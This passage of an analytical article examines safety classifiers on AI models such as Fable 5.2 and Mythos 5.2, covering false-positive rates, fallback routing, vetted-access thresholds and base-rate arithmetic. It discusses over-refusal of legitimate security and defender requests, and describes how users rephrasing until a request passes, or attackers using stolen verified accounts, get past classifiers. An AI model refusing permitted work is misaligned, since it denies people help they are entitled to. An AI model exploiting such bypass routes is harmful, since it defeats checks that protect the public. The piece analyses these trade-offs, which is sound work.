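Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. An equal hit rate with half as many blocks would mean that the classifiers separate harmful from harmless requests better, unless Anthropic also narrowed what it blocks. Help Net Security gives no hit rates for either version. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, warns that the 55 percent comes from the company's own trials and doesn't show how likely a given user's requests are to be blocked. He cites an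 independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to harden an application against attack still fell back to Opus 4.8.

In November, cybersecurity requests that fell back still went to Opus 4.8, as they had in June, although Fable had improved twice since then. A defender whose request falls back therefore loses more than she did at launch. Biology requests that fall back now go to the newer Opus 5.

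### Separate thresholds for verified users

A hospital's security team and an anonymous new account need different thresholds because the base rate of harm differs between the two groups, even when their requests are identical. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests from the public for help breaking into a computer system comes from an attacker, compared with 1 in 10,000 requests from vetted security firms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule that weighs misses against false alarms blocks any request with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, so it blocks the request from the public and allows the one from the firm.

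Anthropic runs verified-access programs for cyber defenders (the Cyber Verification Program) and biomedical researchers (the Life Sciences Verification Program). In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers the model to organizations that pass the vetting, with looser safeguards in their own field. The life sciences program keeps all other safeguards in place, and Anthropic enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government.

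Verifying a user's identity gives better evidence of authorization than the user's own statement, because an attacker can copy a statement more easily than fake a company's identity. The student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study were refused more often when they said they were authorized, and a classifier can't check that claim.

Vetting is also a detector, with misses and false alarms. An attacker who passes vetting or steals a verified account faces a looser classifier than the public does. Anthropic therefore keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, so it can look for misuse afterwards. An honest applicant whom Anthropic rejects is still subject to the public threshold. In November Anthropic invited organizations to apply, so an independent bug hunter or a student may find it hard to get access.

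Some alternatives are less formal. Anthropic says it uses "account trust signals" on Opus 5 and 5.5, which could adjust the threshold without an application, though users can't see the signals. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber program through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. The product limits what customers can do with the model instead of limiting access based on who they are.

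OpenAI also has a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber. A headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes it as able to find and exploit security flaws, and Anthropic's benchmark results list it separately from OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to vetted users, OpenAI has the same two-threshold arrangement as Anthropic has with Fable and Mythos.

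### When nobody can ignore the alarm

Like the cooktop's temperature sensor, Fable's classifiers act without waiting for anyone to respond, so the ordinary cry-wolf effect can't weaken them.

Anthropic's help page suggests that users edit a message and try again, which "often helps". Harmless users who follow that advice learn to rephrase until a request goes through, so they look to the company much like attackers probing the threshold. If many users do this, repeated attempts become a weaker sign of misuse.

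Anthropic hears far more about false alarms than about missed attacks, because angry users complain within hours and an attacker who gets a useful answer won't report it. The factory worker who saw false alarms every day, but almost never saw a missed crack, had a similar reason to keep raising the threshold. Since July, every major update to Fable's safeguards has reduced the number of blocks. This could mean that the classifiers are improving or that the company is giving way to complaints. Published hit rates for each version, measured on the same attacks, would help distinguish the two.

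Researchers publicly objected to the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, called them "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic acknowledged the frustration and described its September changes as a response to customer feedback.

The evidence that users left is much weaker. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His business benefits when people use several models, and users who want to rely less on Claude haven't necessarily left it. None of this coverage includes a count of people who moved to another model because of false alarms.

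If they did leave, Anthropic's figures could look better. Suppose half of the harmless users whose requests set off the hypothetical company's classifier left and the attackers stayed. Daily flags would drop from about 10,090 to 5,090, and the PPV would double from 0.9 to 1.8 percent, even though the classifier was no more accurate. The company would also have lost the people it had interrupted most.
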